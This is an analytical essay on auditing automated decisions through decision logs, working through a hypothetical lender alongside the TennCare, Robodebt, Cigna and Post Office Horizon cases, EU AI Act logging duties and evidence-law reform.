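A is the source's similarity to the answer, B is its average similarity to the reasoning steps that led to the answer, and C is the share of those steps whose similarity to the source exceeds 0.30. D is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of steps. If there are no steps, the software drops B and C and uses 0.8 × A + 0.2 × D.

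In a demonstration, an agent advised a fictional mathematics student to become a policy analyst. The student's social-media profile scored highest of the five sources. Its similarity to the answer was 0.68 and no reasoning steps came before it, so its score was 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74. More than a quarter of that score came from the source's place in the process rather than its content.

According to the paper, the similarity scores are not causal. A similarity score of 0.70 means that the source closely resembles the answer and the reasoning, not that it contributed 70% of the answer. A source can resemble an answer without having affected it, and a decisive source may hardly resemble it. Under R3, for example, an applicant's score of 0.15 is enough for a refusal. If the refusal letter discusses the applicant's spending and never mentions that score, a ranking by similarity would probably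 put the bank statements first.

The paper doesn't always keep to this distinction. In another demonstration, an agent assessed an investment in the chip company NVIDIA. Company accounts had a similarity score of 0.70 and financial news 0.66, and the paper takes this as a sign that the agent appropriately gave more weight to fundamentals than to news. A difference of 0.04 is very weak support for that.

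The panel usefully lets users exclude a source and run the agent again. When the researchers excluded the social-media profile, the agent recommended a career as a data scientist instead. They also report that removing the top-ranked source generally changed the answer more than removing a low-ranked one, so the ranking is a reasonable guide to which sources to test. The evidence of a source's influence comes from the test, although a new run may also differ for other reasons.

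In a small study of 50 people, 92% said the ranked evidence helped them understand and trust the recommendation. The question measured whether people felt helped, and they might have felt that way even if the ranking was wrong.

Anbalagan and colleagues reject chains of thought for oversight, calling self-narrated reasoning "a status update, not auditable evidence". Anyone can recalculate their own similarity scores from the same data, but the scores are still a post-hoc explanation. The evidence is the data beneath the panel, including the sources the agent consulted and what each returned. If the lender used such a panel, it should store that data in its decision log as the agent runs. It could keep the rationale and ranking in a separate file, marked as explanations.

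## When the rule was followed and nobody can answer for the decision

An auditor may find that the lender's March log is unaltered and complete, and that replaying it reproduces all 10,000 results. A refused applicant can still have a complaint that nobody at the lender can answer. The code may misstate the written rule, or the rule may be unlawful. If the rule relies on a learned score, the score may disadvantage one group of applicants. If it relies on an officer, the officer may have confirmed the refusal without reading the file.

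### Code that misstates the rule

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Tennessee's version, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 the state introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which encodes the eligibility rules and can end a person's coverage without anyone looking at the case. Thirty-five children and adults sued the following year in *A.M.C. v. Smith*. Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional guarantee of due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

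A person qualifies for TennCare by fitting any one of more than 40 categories. Several of them protect people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. The "Disabled Adult Child" category covers people who became disabled before they were 22 and lost SSI because they began to receive Social Security through a parent. TennCare ignores that Social Security income. In the "Pickle" category, named after the law that created it, TennCare ignores only later cost-of-living increases. So a person can be far over the income limit for Pickle but well under it for Disabled Adult Child.

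Michael Hill belonged in TennCare's Disabled Adult Child category. When TennCare moved his data into TEDS in January 2019, the system put him in the Pickle category instead. It then applied the Pickle income rule, correctly found that he was over the limit, and began to end his coverage. TennCare did not restore him to the correct category until April 2020, after several appeals and letters from lawyers.

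A sound decision log of his case might have looked like this:

| Check | Log entry | Correct result under the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Income over limit, not eligible | Not eligible |
| Disabled Adult Child | No marker on file, not eligible | Eligible |
| Result | End coverage | Continue coverage |

Replaying this entry through TEDS would give the same result. Separate code written from the text of the rules would catch a mistyped limit in the lender's R2, but it might not catch this error, because it would run on the same recorded inputs. For months, TEDS did not reliably load the markers that identified people in the SSI-related categories. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the recorded inputs with the Social Security Administration's own records.

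DiJuana Davis lost her coverage through a different fault. Her family shared a case number with another family in the old system, and TennCare merged the two. TEDS then sent her letters to the wrong address, got no reply, and in August 2019 ended coverage for Davis and her five children, so she could not have an operation TennCare had already approved. Her log would have shown that information was requested, no reply came, and coverage ended, which is how the rule is supposed to work.

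TEDS also wrote the letters that told people they had lost coverage, using if-then rules to choose the wording. Every letter said, "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found this untrue for people such as Hill, because TEDS could not reliably evaluate the categories they belonged to. Likewise, if software adds "all rules evaluated" to every refusal in a decision log as a fixed phrase, the phrase is no evidence that the rules were evaluated.

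The number of people who wrongly lost coverage because of these defects is uncertain, and the figures in circulation measure other things:

- The lawsuit alleged that flaws in the process had cost about 250,000 children their coverage over paperwork, as WKMS (2024), a public radio station, reported. This is an allegation, and it covers more than coding errors.
- Over 179,000 people received notices that cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the specific rule behind the decision. The court held that these notices were unlawful, but many of the decisions may have been correct.
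- Between March 2019 and October 2022, people filed 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals. TennCare resolved 74,629 of them (84%) in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of these people had probably just sent in a missing document, so they can't all count as victims of the software.

The 84% should still have worried anyone who saw it. Sorting the successful appeals by cause would have given the state a running count of the cases in which TEDS had made a mistake.

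The court found that TennCare knew about the systemic errors and was slow to fix them. TennCare took more than a year after the launch to start double-checking with the Social Security Administration before relying on data showing that a person's SSI had stopped. It did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for widows and widowers until April 2023, and did not add questions about past SSI to its forms until that September. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say over the design, testified that TennCare had also known its notices needed a specific citation. It left a general citation in place for more than three years after finalising the rules because it considered other system changes more urgent.

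The state argued that TEDS was designed to test every category, and that any wrong results came from bad data, workers' mistakes or other defects. A decision log would have supported much of this defence, since it could show that the engine went through its list of categories. The court rejected the defence, holding that TennCare "cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers".

Three further records would have helped. The first is a comparison of each person's category before and after the move to TEDS, with a reason for every change. The second is a set of test cases, with at least one invented person for each category and the correct answer worked out by hand. The third is a defect register listing each known fault, the people it may have affected, and the dates it was reported and repaired. With a defect register, Tennessee could have found the people affected by each fault instead of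 waiting for them to appeal.

After the ruling, the court ordered the two sides to try mediation, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. If mediation failed, the court would hold a hearing on what the state had to do. The centre, which represents the plaintiffs, still described the case as ongoing in its *Litigation* list, updated after August 2025, and said appeals might follow.

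### A rule with no legal basis

In Tennessee, the written rules were largely sound, but the system failed to apply them. The software behind Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but no law permitted the method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

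The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Under Australian law, the amount of these benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme compared the two sets of data and asked people to explain any discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they didn't explain it, the scheme divided the total equally among the fortnights and treated the average as their actual income.

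This works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits work for only part of the year. In a simplified example, a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13.

| For each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
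|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging creates a debt of A$5,850 for someone who owes nothing.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

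The scheme could have had an excellent decision log, recording the tax office's total, the number of fortnights, the average, the benefit paid and the debt. Anyone could have checked the arithmetic, and a replay would have matched in every case. The scheme also applied one method consistently to every decision, so it might have scored well on much of what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity.

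The important evidence was in other files. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averages of this kind. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 did not mention the averaging or the need to change the law. In 2017, members of a tribunal that reviews government decisions ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the people concerned but kept using averages for everyone else. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a test case in court.

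An engine can apply a rule that has no legal authority, just as Clancey found that MYCIN could apply medical rules without containing the reasons for them. An organisation therefore needs a separate record for each rule that gives the provision permitting it, the legal advice and its date, the person who approved it, and any later court or tribunal decision that casts doubt on it. If the Australian government had kept such a record, an auditor could have compared the 2014 advice with the method in use, and the tribunal's rulings would have appeared next to the rule instead of in scattered case files.

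Adding a "legal basis" field to the decision log would achieve little by itself. Tennessee's notices, for example, cited all 95 pages of the law. The record has to include a specific provision and an explanation of how it permits the rule, and someone outside the team that wants the rule should check that explanation. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider creating or empowering a body to audit such decisions.

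A lawful rule may still be unjustified. An applicant with a debt ratio of 41% might ask why the limit in R1 is 40%. To answer, the lender would need evidence of how borrowers on either side of the limit had fared, and the name of the person who chose the limit.

### A score that works against one group

R3 requires the lender to refuse anyone with a score above 0.12. Suppose that the auditor sets the other rules aside and confirms that the engine applied R3 correctly in all 10,000 cases. The applicants came from two groups of 5,000:

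| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Approved | 4,500 (90%) | 4,000 (80%) |
| Decisions that followed R3 | 5,000 (100%) | 5,000 (100%) |

The two groups' refusal rates differ by 10 percentage points. If the true rates were equal, groups of this size would rarely differ by more than 1.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The disparity looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. Group B's refusal rate is twice group A's, but its approval rate is 89% of group A's (80/90). In employment cases, US agencies use a rule of thumb that a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The lender would pass that test. It should therefore choose its measure before seeing the results, for the same reason that it should fix the decision rule for an auditable claim in advance.

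The perfect compliance record doesn't show whether the lender discriminated, because two different situations could have produced it. In one, the score is equally accurate for both groups, and more people in group B have debts they will struggle to repay. In the other, many people in group B have recently moved to the country. They repaid loans reliably abroad, but the model has data only on a short credit history and overestimates their risk. The engine compares each score with 0.12 in both situations, so the entries would look alike.

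Outcome testing can help to distinguish them. The auditor looks at approved applicants whose scores were just below the limit, say between 0.10 and 0.12, and checks how many later defaulted:

| Borrowers with scores of 0.10 to 0.12 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| If the score is equally accurate | 11% default | 11% default |
| If the score overestimates group B's risk | 11% default | 6% default |

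In the second row, the lender holds group B to a stricter standard than group A, although R3 sets the same limit for both. With 400 borrowers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

The auditor should compare borrowers with similar scores, because overall default rates can mislead. Suppose the score is perfectly accurate, most approved borrowers in group A score around 0.02, and most in group B score around 0.10. Group B will then have a much higher default rate, even though the lender applies the same limit to both groups. Someone who saw only the overall rates might conclude that the lender was too generous to group B.

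Nobody knows whether the 1,500 refused applicants would have repaid, which is the harder problem. The lender could ask a credit bureau how these applicants managed loans from other companies, but the data would leave out those who got no loan anywhere. It could also approve a small random share of applicants just above the limit and follow their repayments. This would give the best evidence but lead to some extra defaults.

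Using an accurate score can still be unlawful. Many countries have laws against indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact. Under these laws, a rule that is the same for everyone can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The details vary by country and field, but a common question is whether a less unequal method would have served the same purpose.

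The decision log holds the inputs for every application, so the lender could run all 10,000 again through a model that ignores the length of a person's credit history in the country. Suppose the new model refused 520 people in group A and 700 in group B, and predicted defaults just as well in tests on past loans. The lender would then have to explain why it kept the old one.

These tests all require data on who belongs to which group. The lender's log has no such field, and the law may restrict what the lender can ask. A separate organisation could hold the group data and link it to the log by application number. The lending team would then never see the group data, and the auditor would need to see only totals.

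Equal refusal rates would not have cleared the lender either, since it could still have turned down some applicants because of their group.

The law professor Pauline Kim made a broader version of this argument in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, who had proposed building fairness into a system in advance and proving that the system followed its design. Kim agreed that technical tools are useful but argued that they can't prevent discrimination alone, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Even a careful designer may not foresee how an ordinary input will interact with existing inequality, so someone has to examine the results.

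The lender's model never receives the applicant's group, so a proof that switching the group leaves the score unchanged, like the one Kroll and colleagues describe for gender, would succeed. But the model uses the length of the credit history, which differs between the groups.

Kim and Kroll's group also disagreed about the law. Kroll and colleagues worried that correcting an algorithm after seeing its results might be illegal under *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court case. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion, and the court ruled against the city. Kim reads the decision more narrowly. The firefighters had already taken the exam and had a claim to its results, but a lender that changes its model before the next applicants arrive takes nothing away from anyone.

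Kim has the better argument on whether outcomes need to be tested, but the tools that Kroll and colleagues propose make such tests more reliable. If the lender had switched models several times during March without recording it, the table of refusals would mix their results and nobody could tell which model had caused the disparity. A commitment to one model, or at least a reliable version number in each entry, lets the auditor test the results of a single model.

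### An approval that takes 1.2 seconds

Organisations often respond to worries about automated decisions by adding a person, as the lender does in R2. The insurer Cigna faces litigation over whether its doctors really reviewed the claims they refused through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

The best-known figures come from the news organisation ProPublica and are cited in NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). ProPublica reported that Cigna used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If both figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total.

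Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated the federal law on employee benefits. It also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

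Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case in March 2025 but allowed some of the plaintiffs to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), these claims survived because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Drozd did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was correct or whether the doctors had failed to do their job.

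One part of the ruling shows that a plaintiff's standing can depend on a basic log field, the one recording which process handled a claim. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, Julie Kessel, and the judge accepted that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients cannot see which process handled their claims, but these plaintiffs would have known before they sued if every refusal letter had identified it.

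The case began in 2023, but by late August 2026 no court had decided whether the reviews were genuine. Two named plaintiffs remained after the two sides agreed to drop another in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 12 August. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties said that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were still questioning witnesses, some of them jointly with a similar case in Connecticut. They asked the court to let the plaintiffs seek class-action status on 29 October 2026, with the last brief on the request due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

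Whether or not the allegation is upheld, it shows how timestamps can serve as evidence. A log that contains only "denied, reviewed by Dr X" looks the same whether the doctor spent a second or an hour on the claim. If the log also records when the doctor opened the claim and signed it, a gap of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that no one read a medical file in between.

A short review time in the log doesn't prove that the doctor failed to read the file, because the doctor might have read it earlier or in another program. If a doctor signs 50 claims with one click, dividing the total time by 50 gives a low average that may leave out an hour of preparation. Some refusals may also need hardly any medical judgment, such as when the same bill arrives twice. An organisation that wants to rely on such explanations should record the preparation too.

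The lender's entry for 12 March has the same weakness. The engine proposed the refusal at 10:15 and officer 27 confirmed it at 10:41, but the application may have spent nearly all of those 26 minutes in a queue. If the case system shows that the officer opened the file at 10:40:58 and confirmed the refusal at 10:41:00, the review took two seconds. The refusal would still meet R2 as defined in the auditable claim, because a signed-in officer recorded a decision before the letter went out.

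Short times can expose an empty review, but long ones don't prove a real one, since the officer could have opened the file and gone for coffee. An employer that sets a minimum time of five minutes may simply teach officers to leave files open for five minutes. A claim that people genuinely review large refusals therefore needs other evidence:

- **Capacity.** If a careful review takes ten minutes, the 637 reviews in March needed about 106 hours. If officers had only 40 hours for this work, they averaged less than four minutes per case.
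- **Planted errors.** Each month, the lender could slip in 20 test files with an obvious mistake, such as an income that doesn't match the payslip. An officer who confirms 18 of them is not checking the payslips.
- **Second readings.** Another officer could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. If the second officer would have approved 8 of 100 refused loans and the first officer never overturns anything, the first review is probably a formality.

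The third test is better than looking only at how often officers overturn the engine's decisions, because an officer who never overturns one may be careless, or the engine may be right every time.

Written reasons also help if they refer to facts that an officer could have found only in the file. But they are weaker evidence now that a language model can write a specific, convincing paragraph in seconds. If an officer uses a model, the log should store its draft and the officer's changes.

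Officers also need the power to disagree. Suppose the lender requires a manager's permission to overturn a refusal but not to confirm one, and judges officers by how many cases they close. An officer may then read every file carefully and still confirm refusals that seem wrong. To detect this, the auditor would need the lender's instructions, its performance targets and the results of earlier attempts to overturn the engine's decisions.

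### Dividing responsibility

In each of these cases, several people or organisations made the choices that led to the result. The consulting firm Deloitte designed and built TEDS, and Hagan approved the design. Another contractor ran the call centre, where a representative left a word out of one family's address. The Social Security Administration sometimes supplied faulty data. In *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, Pradhan and Liss describe a legal declaration about the Davis family in which Hagan wrote that TennCare and Deloitte had together designed the rules for converting the old data. Hagan also cited a worker's typing error from 2017.

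The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held that the state must answer for all of this to the people who lost coverage. That is sensible, because someone like Davis can't find out which contractor caused an error and shouldn't have to. But the only defendant was the director of TennCare, so the court did not decide how much of the fault was Deloitte's.

The lender should likewise answer to the applicant for the whole decision. It then needs records that show where an error came from, so that the right party can fix it and, if a contract provides for this, pay for it. Assume that the lender bought its engine from one company and its default model from another:

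| Party | What it decided | Records that would assign responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rule author (the lender's credit committee) | The text of R1 to R3 and the limits of 40% and 0.12 | Signed approval of version 4, legal advice, evidence for each limit |
| Vendor of the engine | How the code carries out the text | Link from each rule to its code, test cases and results, defect register |
| Model developer | How an application becomes a score | Description of the training data, accuracy for each group, stated limits on use |
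| Operator (the lender's lending team) | Which versions to run, what data to feed them, how to handle complaints and reviews | Decision log, review log, outcome tests, complaints and the response to each |

Suppose an outcome test finds that the score overestimates group B's risk. If the developer claimed in its documents that the model was equally accurate for people with short credit histories, the developer has to explain the discrepancy. If the developer warned against using the model for them, the credit committee or the lending team ignored the warning. If the developer never tested this group and the lender never asked, both share the blame. The decision log would be identical in all three cases.

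The dates on these records matter as much as their content. Many failures begin with an honest mistake, and responsibility shifts once somebody reports it. If a loan officer told the engine's vendor in April that R2 had a limit of 500,000 euros and the vendor did nothing until September, the vendor bears the most responsibility. But if the officer's email stayed in a manager's inbox at the lender, the vendor could not have known. In Tennessee, the court found a violation of disability law largely because of the delay in fixing known defects, not just because of the defects themselves.

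Approvals need the same care as officers' confirmations. A committee member who signs version 4 along with 30 other documents may have read none of them. The signature assigns responsibility but doesn't prove that the member understood the rules. It is still worth having, because people who know their name will be on a rule have a reason to read it.

A vendor's records can matter to more than one customer. In July 2026, KFF Health News reported that Michigan's eligibility system, which Deloitte also runs, had wrongly denied coverage to people with disabilities or given them more limited benefits, and that similar problems had occurred in Texas. A Deloitte spokesperson said the company had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities". Outsiders can't easily resolve this disagreement, because each state has only its own logs and complaints. If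 contracts required the vendor to report every confirmed defect to all customers with similar software, other states could check their own cases when one state found an error.

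## Using the log before regulators, courts and the people affected

Suppose the applicant from 12 March complains to a regulator, sues the lender and asks it for reasons. The regulator will want to know whether the lender met its legal duties, which may include keeping a log. The court has to decide whether it can rely on the log as evidence. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan, and the log holds only part of the answer.

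### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its most detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including software that assesses whether individuals are creditworthy, so the lender's default model would probably qualify. The rule engine alone might not, because under the Act's introductory recitals, software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI. A lender that dropped R3 could therefore avoid these duties, even though its log would be easier to check.

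The Act calls a system's developer the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The lender bought its model, so it is a deployer. Three articles deal with logs:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
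| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months; monitor the system; give oversight to people with the competence and authority for it |

Article 12 gives three purposes for the log: identifying risks and major changes to the system, letting the provider follow its performance after sale, and letting the deployer monitor its use. Proving that a decision followed the deployer's own rules is not among them. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It sets none for credit, so a log that held the model's score and nothing about R2 might satisfy Article 12.

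None of the three articles requires a hash chain, an outside checkpoint or a second writer. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter them, but the lender has more reason than any outsider to edit its own log.

Another gap is that the lender must keep only the logs "under its control." If the vendor hosts the lender's engine, the log may be on the vendor's servers and outside the lender's control. The lender should therefore secure access to the log in its contract with the vendor.

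Six months is also short for applicants who complain late, but other laws may require the lender to keep its records for longer. In the United States, Regulation B, the main federal rule on fair lending, requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months. EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but it allows data to be kept for the defence of legal claims. The lender could reasonably keep its basic entries for as long as an applicant can sue.

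These duties do not yet apply, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Credit assessment is among the postponed Annex III uses, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The refusal of 12 March 2026 therefore falls outside the logging duties. The lender's current model might stay outside them even after 2027, because the Act generally covers a private company's existing system only if its design changes significantly.

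Two technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts at the end of 2025. A draft may be a useful checklist, but it gives a company no legal protection. The Act's presumption that a system meets a requirement applies only if the system follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

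A regulator may also ask whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group, which the lender's log can't show because it doesn't record ethnicity. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use such sensitive data to detect bias if other data would not be enough and they protect it strictly. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and no other party may access it. This access restriction could prevent a separate organisation from holding the ethnicity data and linking it to the log.

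### The Horizon convictions and the presumption about computers

Britain's Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters run its local branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and if a sub-postmaster had less, the Post Office demanded the difference. Many were also prosecuted for theft or false accounting, usually by the Post Office itself. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* reports over 900 wrongful convictions.

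In 2019, after sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and these sometimes looked like the sub-postmaster's own. The log was therefore poor evidence of what had happened and who had done it, and most sub-postmasters had no second record to compare it with. In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

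English law once required more proof. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed two things:

- Nobody had reasonable grounds to believe that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate.
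- The computer had been operating properly, or any fault had not affected the document.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. The Commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data, and that complex systems were becoming hard to certify. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If the other side produces such evidence, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it was working correctly.

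A false shortfall in Horizon looked exactly like one caused by theft. To challenge it, a sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon might be wrong, and most of that evidence belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. For example, Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing in the civil case.

The presumption also has a statistical weakness. Suppose software keeps accounts for 10,000 branches and in one month creates a false shortfall in 1% of them, while 0.5% of sub-postmasters steal. That produces 100 false shortfalls and 50 genuine ones. The software is right about 99% of branches, yet two-thirds of the people it implicates are innocent. A court needs to know how reliable the system is in the kind of case before it, and a good overall record doesn't establish that.

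### What has happened to the presumption since 2025

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. In September 2026, the ministry was still promising on its web page to provide a summary of the responses "in due course".

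A decision log would be hard to classify under that distinction because one entry can contain both recorded and generated data. In the lender's entry, the system recorded the 60,000 euros that the applicant typed into a form, while the model generated the score of 0.15 and the engine generated "R3 fired". PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that responded to the ministry, separates rule-based systems from complex probabilistic AI. That division would suit the lender's entry better, since a court could check the R3 result by comparing two numbers but would need evidence about the model before trusting the score as a prediction.

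Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) includes an amendment of 11 February that would have restored section 69. By 10 March, its supporters had a more flexible version, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament. It would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

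Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment after discussions with the minister, who preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, asked for the civil rules to change too, a change that would matter in a dispute over a loan. There is little sign of progress so far. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, from the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, mostly took effect on 5 October and contain nothing on computer evidence.

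Meanwhile, the Post Office was still defending an older conviction. Lord Beamish told the Lords about Capture, a floppy-disk program that some branches used before Horizon. According to Parallel Parliament, the government had agreed to compensate people affected by Capture, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. The convicted sub-postmaster had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

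### Who should have to prove that software works

The best argument for placing the burden on the party that relies on software is that this party can usually get the evidence. A lender has its rules, logs and test results, or can demand them from its suppliers, while the applicant has only a letter. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could dispute a computer error without proper access to the system that made it.

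Other countries already require more proof. Lord Arbuthnot, citing what the minister had written to him, told the Lords that France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He added that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The comparison is only rough, because their courts also differ in other ways.

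The main objection to making prosecutors prove from scratch that every device worked is that it would cause long delays, because they use computer evidence in nearly every case, including huge numbers of driving offences. The government made this argument in 2024. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so pervasive could not be allowed to remain above the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

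Requiring proof would also achieve little if courts accepted a formal assurance. Fujitsu employees kept signing statements in Post Office cases that repeated the old wording of section 69 almost exactly, including that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times. The lender's vendor could sign the same statement about an engine that applied R2 at 500,000 euros instead of 50,000. Better disclosure might have prevented many of the Horizon convictions without changing the presumption. But Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was unsound from the start because the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong.

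The March amendment was a sensible compromise. It would have admitted undisputed records and required proof only where there was a real challenge. For this to work, the threshold for a challenge would have to be low, and the party with the software would have to disclose the software's known defects before the other side could identify the relevant one.

If the applicant claimed that no officer had reviewed the refusal, for example, the lender could answer with specific evidence:

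| What the court might doubt | What the lender could produce |
|---|---|
| Whether the entry is the original | The outside checkpoint from the evening of 12 March |
| Whether an officer acted before the letter left | The separate review log and the dispatch firm's record |
| Whether the engine applied version 4 correctly | A replay with independently written code |
| Whether a known fault affected the case | The engine's defect register for March |

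The court might still find that the officer's review was too quick to be genuine. This evidence also wouldn't show that the model was right about the risk of default, but the lender wouldn't have to prove that to show that it followed R2.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

US federal courts apply a reliability test, Rule 702, to expert witnesses, including experts who use AI. A party might avoid this test by presenting AI output through a witness who only ran the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to prevent this. The first version, published in August 2025, would have required machine-generated output to pass the Rule 702 test if it was equivalent to expert opinion and no expert presented it.

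Some respondents saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union said that parties were already using AI output without experts, particularly in criminal cases. Many respondents thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 refers to artificial intelligence instead and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

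The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, perhaps through validation studies, that its error rate is low. A lender with an unexplainable model would therefore do better to present evidence of how often the model's predictions are right than a persuasive explanation of its decision about one applicant.

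Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided not to release the revised draft for comment, and its parent body left it for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Before the parent body's decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

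Even if the rule took effect, much of the lender's log would probably fall outside it. The entry "R3 fired" records that 0.15 was greater than 0.12, which would not normally count as an expert opinion. The rule could cover the score if the lender used it to prove that the applicant was likely to default, but the score's accuracy as a prediction wouldn't matter if the lender used it only to prove what number the engine received.

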